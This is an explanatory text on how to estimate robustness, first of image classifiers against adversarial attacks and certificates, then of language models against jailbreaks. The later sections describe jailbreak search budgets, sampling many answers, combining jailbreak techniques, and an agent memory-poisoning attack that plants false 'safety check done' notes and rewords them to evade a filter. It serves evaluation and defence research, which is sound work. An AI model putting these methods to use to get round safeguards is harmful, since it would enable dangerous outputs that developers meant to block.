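An adversarial example proves that a model is not robust on one image, but a failed search does not prove that the model is robust there, because the attack tests only a tiny part of the allowed set. With whole-number pixel levels, a radius of 8 lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image take up to 17 levels, so the set can contain about 10^3,780 images. An attack with 10,000 passes tests at most 10,000 of them.

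Random sampling doesn't certify robustness either, because robustness requires that no point in the allowed set is adversarial. If a model correctly classifies 300 random points from the set, one can be 95% confident only that at most about 1% of the set is adversarial.

A failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on the attack's miss rate, the share of breakable images that the attack fails to break. Write c for the clean accuracy, s for the attack estimate, m for the miss rate and R for the true robust accuracy. The surviving images are the robust ones plus the missed ones, so

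$$s = R + m(c - R), \qquad R = \frac{s - mc}{1 - m}$$

Suppose a model has 95% clean accuracy and 70% accuracy under attack. If the attack misses 5% of breakable images, the true robust accuracy is 68.7%. If it misses half of them, the true robust accuracy is 45%. The evaluation measures both accuracies but not the share of breakable images the attack misses, so justifying trust in a strong attack requires showing that this share is small.

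### The complexity of attacking and of proving

Finding an adversarial example can be as hard as solving a 3-SAT problem. In 3-SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false variables with "or", some of them negated, and the task is to find values that make every clause true at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems that encode 3-SAT as networks of ReLUs, units that output max(0, x).

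If 1 means true and 0 means false, the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 when it is true. Two more units per variable can penalise values between 0 and 1. For example, max(0, a) − 2 max(0, a − 0.5) is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. An attack that starts with every variable at 0.5 and has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 can reach every assignment, but it brings the sum of the clause outputs and penalties to zero only if it finds an assignment that makes every clause true.

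Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete. A proposed example is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly for every network, and an algorithm that did could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, including 3-SAT. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. No known kind of proof is short and quick to check for every robust image, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

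Marro and Lombardi also proved that finding weights that make a network robust on even a single input belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe is harder still. The defender's weights must withstand every perturbation, while the attacker needs to find only one that works. They suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attacks keep breaking new defences.

These results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct, which training does not usually produce. PGD typically breaks an undefended ResNet-50 in about three iterations. Proofs can also be easy. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact solver on two digit classifiers that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image on the first and 136 seconds on the second. Only about 121 ReLUs per image could switch between zero and positive output within the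 allowed set on the first network, compared with 546 on the second.

Worst-case hardness doesn't imply that an attack will fail on a particular network, or that an image that survives the attack is robust. It also doesn't indicate how large the error in an attack estimate is.

### Levelling off and agreement

The argument for trusting a strong attack's estimate is that the estimate has stopped falling, different attacks give nearly the same figure, and attacks come close to the exact answer on networks where a solver can compute it.

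An attack that is still breaking new images hasn't finished, so it matters whether the estimate has levelled off. If the last hundred restarts broke only two images out of 10,000, another hundred will probably break few more. But this is evidence only about more restarts of the same attack. An image that breaks in one restart out of 10,000 has a 99% chance of surviving a hundred. When the gradient is exactly zero, as in one version of the Sabre defence, the estimate levels off immediately, even if the model is fragile.

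Agreement between attacks is better evidence if the attacks fail for different reasons. Ecologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. Suppose attack A breaks 300 images, attack B breaks 280, and 270 of these are the same. If the attacks succeed independently, the total number of breakable images is about

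$$\frac{300 \times 280}{270} \approx 311$$

Together the attacks have broken 310, so only about one would be left.

The objection to this calculation is that attacks on the same model are rarely independent. Gradient masking can defeat every attack that follows gradients, and the calculation then misses the images that only other kinds of attack can break. Agreement between a gradient-based attack, a gradient-free one and one designed for the defence is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among ten versions of PGD, although all three could still share a weakness that nobody has thought of.

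### Comparisons with exact answers

The third premise is the only one that measures the miss rate directly. Tjeng and colleagues describe the network to a solver as a set of linear constraints. If x is the input to a ReLU and is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge x, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le x - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting a = 0 forces y to 0, and a = 1 forces y to equal x. The solver searches over the values of a until it finds an adversarial example or has ruled out every combination. A ReLU that cannot switch within the allowed set needs no such variable, so the network with fewer switching ReLUs was faster to solve.

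The table shows robust accuracy in percent, converted from the published error rates. "LP" and "SDP" networks were each trained to make a particular kind of proof easier, and "Adv" networks were trained adversarially. The solver's two bounds are equal for networks where it settled every image. Otherwise, they differ by the percentage of images on which it ran out of time.

| Network | Radius | PGD estimate | Solver's upper bound | Solver's lower bound | Earlier certificate |
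|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, LP | 0.1 | 97.38 | 97.27 | 97.26 | 95.55 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.1 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 95.62 | 94.18 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, Adv | 0.1 | 95.90 | 95.79 | 92.79 | |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adv | 0.1 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 90.26 | 84.59 |
| MNIST, fully connected, SDP | 0.1 | 88.49 | 85.64 | 69.19 | 65.23 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.2 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 89.32 | 82.50 |
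| MNIST, large convolutional, LP | 0.3 | 80.30 | 75.88 | 75.81 | 58.02 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.3 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 74.21 | 64.97 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, LP | 0.4 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 51.02 | 37.51 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, LP | 2/255 | 51.77 | 50.16 | 49.80 | 46.41 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, LP | 8/255 | 23.48 | 22.71 | 22.40 | 21.48 |

At a radius of 0.1, PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value on both networks for which the solver gave an exact answer. At 0.4, it was 9.76 points too high. Miss rates are larger than these gaps because they count only breakable images, and most test images are either robust or misclassified without an attack. The network at radius 0.4 has a clean accuracy of 73.87%, and 22.85% of the test images are breakable. PGD broke 13.09% and missed 9.76%, a miss rate of 43%. On the other four networks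 with exact answers, the miss rate was between 11% and 21%.

PGD was far more likely to miss an image whose minimal adversarial distance was close to the radius. Such an image has adversarial examples only near the edge of the allowed set, often in a small region that a search can easily miss.

These figures measure the accuracy of one attack that predates AutoAttack, mostly on digit classifiers, where later work found that PGD needs many restarts. Stronger attacks should do better. Marro and Lombardi compared the smallest perturbation found by a pool of seven attacks with the exact minimum on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks' perturbation was on average between 2.04% and 4.65% larger. A fitted relation between the two distances had an average R² above 0.99, so the attack distance closely predicted the exact one.

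When an attack overestimates minimal adversarial distances, the error in robust accuracy depends on how many images have a minimal distance just below the chosen radius. If every attack distance is 3% too large, the attack misses only images whose minimal distance is between about 97% and 100% of the radius. If minimal distances are spread evenly from zero to twice the radius, that is about 1.5% of the images, so the estimated robust accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points too high.

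The same correction, dividing each attack distance by, say, 1.04, is not trustworthy for a large network. Exact distances are available only for networks on which a solver can finish, so the calibration sample leaves out the networks for which an evaluator would need the correction. A large network may also have many more local maxima where an attack can get stuck. The size of the error also depends on the pool of attacks used, and would change with fewer iterations or other losses.

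Gradient masking is a more serious problem because it can produce errors far larger than 5%. For the Regularization defence, PGD estimated robust accuracy at 52.77% when the true value was below 1%, and a small adjustment to the distances would not have fixed that. The corrected distance also isn't a bound, since it may be larger or smaller than the true distance. The evaluator can't check which without an exact answer for the large network.

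### Three kinds of certificate

Unlike an attack, a certification method gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Bound propagation, for example, works layer by layer, computing a range for each unit that contains every value the unit can take when the input stays within the allowed set. If the lower bound on the true class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the image is robust.

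The ranges are often too wide. Suppose an input can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, two hidden units both copy it, and the true class's lead is the first unit minus the second plus 0.15. The lead is always 0.15. Simple interval arithmetic forgets that the two units move together, so it combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other:

$$0.4 - 0.6 + 0.15 = -0.05$$

A proof of robustness can fail even when the model is robust, because approximation errors accumulate over many layers. A failed proof is therefore no more conclusive than a failed attack.

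A complete verifier continues until it has an answer, for example by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. If the input lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the lowest possible lead is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.05. It is also 0.05 for inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. Both are positive, so one split completes the proof. On a real network, the number of parts can double with every split, which makes the problem hard in the worst case.

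Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning class has a probability of at least p > 1/2, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The evaluator estimates p from a finite sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that more confidence takes more computation. In one extreme case, a method for labelling every pixel of a street scene used 153,600 noisy copies and took 1,204 seconds per image, according to Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness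 Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*.

Some networks avoid most of this work because their design sets a proven limit on how fast the true class's lead can change as the input changes, whereas CLEVER only estimates that limit. A single forward pass through such a network gives a certified radius. A loose limit makes the radius small, so designers also have to train the network to produce large leads.

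### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

A certificate and an attack together give an interval that contains the true robust accuracy, as long as both use the same model, test images, norm and radius. An attack on an ordinary network and a certificate for its smoothed version do not give such an interval, because they evaluate two different classifiers.

The width of the bracket varies greatly. The first five rows of the table come from Lai and colleagues, the next two from Ladner and colleagues, and the text-model rows from *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Widths are in percentage points, and all other figures are in percent.

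| Model | Allowed change | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IBP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SABR | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.3 | 35.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, SABR | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet-M | ℓ2, 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet-M | ℓ2, 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.49 | 36.83 | 1.34 |
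| CIFAR-10, wide CNN-7 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 60.28 | 74.61 | 14.33 |
| Small text models | synonyms | 0 | about 50 | about 50 |

The bracket is narrowest for a network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), which optimizes the network to be easy to certify. Its clean accuracy is 48.9%, and at most 13.6% of the test images are breakable. The attack missed at most about 0.1% of all images, which gives a miss rate below 1%, ignoring rounding. The attack estimate for this network is therefore provably almost exact.

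This precision came with lower accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at the same radius, is very likely the more robust of the two, but nobody has proved it. Training for easy proofs usually restricts a network so much that it loses accuracy. Without such training, the provable bounds are weak even for small networks. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance on their test networks was less than half the true minimal distance.

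For the two CNN-7 networks, the complete verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each test image. The upper bound in the table counts both the images it certified and those on which it ran out of time. This assumes that it found a counterexample for every other correctly classified image. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 image checks ended without an answer, and these checks took over 800 hours of running time.

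An evaluation can leave the true robust accuracy very uncertain, as it did for the text models that Xie and Alanwar studied in November 2026. These were small networks that classify film reviews, and the attacker could replace words with synonyms. Clean accuracy was between 85.8% and 90.8%. Attacks reduced it to about 50%, and bound propagation certified nothing, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%. Certification was harder than the task the model faces because it had to cover a whole box of word vectors around each word's synonyms.

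Xie and Alanwar also trained models for certification. One had a clean accuracy of 83.7% and was certified on 72.2% of the reviews for any number of copies of a block of neutral text placed before the review. The uncertainty about the ordinary models therefore comes from how they were trained as well as from the task.

### The 2026 verification competition

The results of the latest competition for verifiers, announced in July 2026, show how much complete verification has improved. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108.

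One entry works as a measure of what an ordinary attack can do. SuperSimple runs PGD and then tries a standard form of bound propagation, with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. The contrast is sharper on two sets of image classifiers:

| Problems | Total | Winner's proofs | Winner's counterexamples | SuperSimple's proofs | SuperSimple's counterexamples |
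|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 networks | 200 | 127 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Networks with certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

PGD found as many counterexamples as the best verifier on both sets, which supports the premise that attacks come close to the exact answer, even on networks with millions of weights. But the winner left 40 problems unsolved in the first set and 22 in the second, and these could have adversarial examples that PGD also missed. Several verifiers run a similar attack before they attempt a proof, so they may miss the same counterexamples as PGD. The researchers who proposed the two sets selected the problems partly for their difficulty, so the counts don't give a miss rate for an ordinary test set.

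Certificates also depend on correct software. Eight of the 13 competing programs gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample; the winner gave one and the fourth-placed program gave 94. The organisers can detect a false proof only when another program finds a valid counterexample, and otherwise the proof counts as correct.

Many verifiers also model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can change the predicted class when two class scores are almost equal. A certificate for the mathematical network may therefore fail on the program that people use. An adversarial example doesn't have this weakness if the evaluator tests it on that program.

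### Testing the attack on a known answer

When no certificate is available, an evaluator can at least test whether the attack can find an adversarial example known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to plant one. The evaluator samples points around a test image and replaces only the last layer of the defended network. The new layer is fitted to assign points close to the image to one class and at least one point near the edge of the allowed set to another. The planted point is an adversarial example for the modified network, so a good attack should find it or another like it.

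The test must be hard enough that random guessing seldom succeeds. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack in the original evaluation failed the test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. If an attack on the modified network finds an adversarial example for only 60 of 100 images with planted examples, its miss rate there is 40%, and its robustness estimate for the original network deserves little trust.

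Passing the test is weaker evidence about an attack than failing it. The test replaces the model's last layer, which changes the scores that the attack follows, so the planted adversarial example may be easier to find than adversarial examples in the original model. An attack could therefore pass the test but fail against a defence whose masking is in the original last layer.

The verification competition uses the same idea to catch false proofs. Some problems in its SoundnessBench set contain hidden counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong.

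Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for signs of trouble in the attack's own run. They propose six indicators:

| Indicator | Sign of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or missing | Replace the blocking operation in the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss jumps between nearby points or repeated runs | Average the gradient over many samples |
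| Silent success | The run finds an adversarial example but returns another point | Keep the best point of the run |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving at the end | Run more iterations or change the step size |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a substitute model but not the real one | Choose a closer substitute |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss or redesign the attack |

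The last check is useful because the attack should always succeed. An attacker with no limit on changes to the image could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so an attack that still fails must be defective.

All six indicators can be clear even when an adversarial example exists. In the three-class example with a V-shaped margin loss, the attack starts at δ = 0.1 and stops at δ = 1. The gradient is informative, the predictions are stable, the run converges without passing through an adversarial example, and the attack uses no substitute model. With the limit on δ removed, the attack succeeds as soon as δ exceeds 1.25. But the model also misclassifies the input at δ = −1, and the attack never tries negative values of δ.

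### Statements that an evaluation supports

Each row pairs a conclusion that follows from a result with one that people often draw from it by mistake.

| Result | Licensed | Not licensed |
|---|---|---|
| A checked adversarial example | "The model is not robust on this input at this radius." | "The model is fragile on most inputs." |
| No adversarial example after 10,000 passes | "This attack, with these settings, found none." | "The input is robust." |
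| An attack estimate of 60% | "At most 60% of these test inputs are robust." | "At least 60% are robust," or "about 60% are robust." |
| An estimate that has levelled off | "More iterations of this attack would probably change little." | "A different attack would change little." |
| Close agreement with exact answers on small networks | "The attack was accurate on those networks." | "It is equally accurate on a large network or a new defence." |
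| Estimates of 60% for P and 55% for Q | "P withstood this attack on more of the inputs." | "P is more robust than Q." |
| A certified accuracy of 35.3% and an attack estimate of 35.4% | "The true value on these inputs lies between the two." | "The same holds at another radius or in another norm." |
| A certificate for an unlabelled input | "No allowed perturbation changes the prediction." | "The prediction is correct." |
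| An attack that finds planted examples | "The attack can find known examples in the modified model." | "The original model has no examples left to find." |

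## Estimating the robustness of language models with limited compute

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. An evaluator estimates a model's robustness by trying to jailbreak it on a list of harmful requests and counting the successes. This resembles attacking an image classifier, but it lacks several things that make image attacks easy to interpret.

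The attacker can write any prompt, with no perturbation radius as a limit, so there is no small set of allowed inputs to search or certify. The search is also discrete, because a token (a word or part of a word) can only be swapped for another token, while a pixel can be changed slightly along a gradient. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 ways to add 20 tokens to a request, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps to try.

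Successful attacks are also harder to recognise on language models than on classifiers. A classifier's label can be checked against the correct one, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Evaluators usually leave this to a grader, which is another language model and can be wrong.

A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. Under plain random sampling, every possible answer has a positive probability, so a model without filters always has some chance of giving a harmful answer. Strictly speaking, its true robust accuracy is zero. It is more useful to measure how often an attack succeeds and how much compute it needs.

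### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Success within k samples, written ASR@k, counts a request as broken if at least one of k sampled answers is harmful. If request i has probability p_i of producing a harmful answer on each independent draw, the expected value over n requests is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

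As with restarts, using the average p for every request overestimates how many requests will break. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests without any attack. Sampling one answer per request broke 12% of the requests, ten answers broke 31%, 100 broke 44% and 1,000 broke 61%. If every request had a 12% chance of breaking per answer, ten answers would have broken 72%, but some requests break almost at once and others hardly ever do.

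A success rate for single attempts therefore doesn't measure what a persistent attacker could achieve. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models, and in November 2026 it listed 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse. Repeating an attack 100 times could raise that to 76% if every attack has the same 1.4% chance of working on each attempt, but wouldn't raise it at all if 1.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do.

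### Sampling compared with optimisation

Beyer and colleagues asked how an attacker should divide compute between improving a prompt and sampling more answers to it. They tested five attacks on 100 requests from the standard HarmBench collection. The attacks included Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and forward passes to test them, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. The four target models were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two older Llama models with extra safety training.

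They measured compute in floating-point operations, counting two per parameter per token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass. Generating a 256-token answer with Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3.8 trillion operations. One optimisation step uses as much compute as sampling 35 answers for PAIR, 92 for GCG and 392 for the most compute-intensive attack. A GCG run of 250 steps therefore uses as much compute as sampling 23,000 answers, yet the usual evaluation samples only one answer at the end.

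Optimising for fewer steps and then sampling 100 to 200 answers required the least compute to match the harm achieved by the usual method, reducing compute by a factor of up to 100. At equal compute, sampling more answers raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. For higher levels of harm, the best number of answers was near 500, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

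Sampling does so well partly because much of the optimisation achieves little. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they ran. GCG mostly made refusals rarer, without making the other answers more harmful.

An ordinary image classifier gives the same label every time it sees the same image, so an attacker who wants another chance has to restart the attack. With a language model, the attacker can sample another answer to the same prompt, which takes only the compute needed to generate it. Restarts can still find prompts that work on requests where the first prompt almost never does, and some optimisation is worth the compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps of GCG with a modified objective, followed by sampling 50 answers, succeeded on 64% of requests. This was slightly higher than the success rate from sampling 1,000 answers without an attack, and took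 about half the compute.

The number of samples can also change which model looks more robust. The table gives success rates under GCG in percent.

| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 6 | 37 |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 when each model gives one answer and less robust when each gives 50. With only 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so these gaps could be chance. The order also reversed in a separate comparison after 250 steps. With one answer, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against Gemma and 37% against Llama 3.1, while with 50 answers they succeeded 87% and 79% of the time. Under the BEAST attack, however, Llama 3.1 was less robust at both sample counts.

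### Errors by the grader

More samples also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 50 harmless answers is about 40%. Attacks on image classifiers don't produce false successes in this way. Unless someone checks the successes, the measured success rate is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the share of requests that the attacker can break.

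Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 answers that the grader had flagged as harmful. The grader was correct on 59% of those from the one-answer baseline and on 54% of those from borderline cases, where it had flagged only one of the sampled answers to a request. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 with 50 answers from 65% to 62%. The change is small because most successful attacks had several flagged answers, and an attack succeeds if even one is harmful.

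This correction assumes that the grader's errors are independent. If the grader misunderstands a request, it may wrongly flag every answer to that request, and the true rate would be lower. The one-answer correction is also inconsistent, because the corrected rate for Llama 3.1 is given as 25%, but multiplying 32% by 59% gives 19%.

### Robustness as a price

Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another complies on the tenth. The attack success rate within ten attempts is 100% for both, although the second model took ten times the effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) uses this example to argue for measuring the compute an attack needs to reach a given success rate, such as 50%.

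They record the price as infinite if the attack doesn't reach that rate within ten steps, so an infinite price doesn't mean the model would resist a longer run or a different attack. For example, Qwen3-4B has an infinite price under GCG, which broke 36% of requests, but PAIR broke 98% of them and a set of simple prompt templates broke 86%.

Time is another possible unit. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although the testers still broke every system.

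In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, state the price in dollars. They tested 1,500 combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 random and 500 chosen by an expert, on 360 requests divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

To save compute, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak. The first stage loses few good candidates, since a combination with a 75% success rate would fail it only about 3% of the time.

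The table shows the results for the four flagship models of July 2026. The price is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than an estimated $14,000 |

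Timm and colleagues also tested three earlier models and found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but none for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The July edition predates models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan's tracker covers.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, reports a lowest price of $24, for cyber threats on Grok 4.5. It also suggests that $58 buys a jailbreak that works in every domain, but the technical report requires success in only one domain and found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

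The cost per jailbreak depends on how it is calculated. Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found counts near-copies as separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues' second method discounts near-copies and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. By this method, a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $206, more than in the other three domains where they found jailbreaks. The ranking of the models is the same under both methods.

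A successful attack gives an upper bound on the price of finding a jailbreak, because a better search can only lower it. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The bound applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, since the price excludes the work of building it.

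The grader's errors mostly make the models look more robust than they are. On 600 answers labelled by people, the grader missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. It missed 33% of the jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber. If the biology misses were random, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% bar. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the bar for biology on Grok 4.3. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in cyber.

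### Confidence limits after zero successes

Even when every attempt fails, we can estimate an upper limit on how often that kind of attempt would succeed. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 failures, the limit is about 1%.

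The Wilson interval, a common two-sided alternative, gives a slightly higher limit. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{303.84} \approx 1.3\%$$

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) reports this limit for a defence of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. The attacker plants a false note in the agent's memory that a safety check has already taken place. The defence lets the agent skip the check only if a separate, protected log confirms that the check took place. None of 300 attacks succeeded.

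The 300 attempts used five kinds of false note, each tried 20 times in three scenarios, so the 1.3% limit applies to further attempts with the same mix of notes and scenarios. For the share of new kinds of note that would work, the sample is only five, and the 95% limit is 45% even if those five were selected at random. The design of this defence is a better argument for it, because changing the note doesn't change the log.

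An upper limit on the attack success rate may not hold for a different attacker. Rahman and Kim also tested SENTINEL, an older defence that looks for suspicious wording in the notes. With GPT-4o as the agent, none of 180 openly worded attacks succeeded, giving an upper limit of 2.1%. When they reworded the notes to avoid the suspicious phrases, all 300 attacks succeeded.

The $14,000 estimate also uses the rule of three. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that at most about three in 1,000 work. An attacker would then need at least 333 tries on average, and multiplying that by the cost per try gives a minimum average cost. A lucky attacker could pay much less, because even if exactly three in 1,000 worked, the first 100 tries would include a success 26% of the time.

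The dollar amount is also less specific to each model than it looks. Timm and colleagues' formula includes each developer's price per query, yet the published limit is $14,200 for all 12 model-domain pairs in which no attack succeeded, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that learn from the model's responses, because these take too much compute. Such attacks can matter a great deal. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 language-model defences with stronger adaptive attacks. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for the majority.
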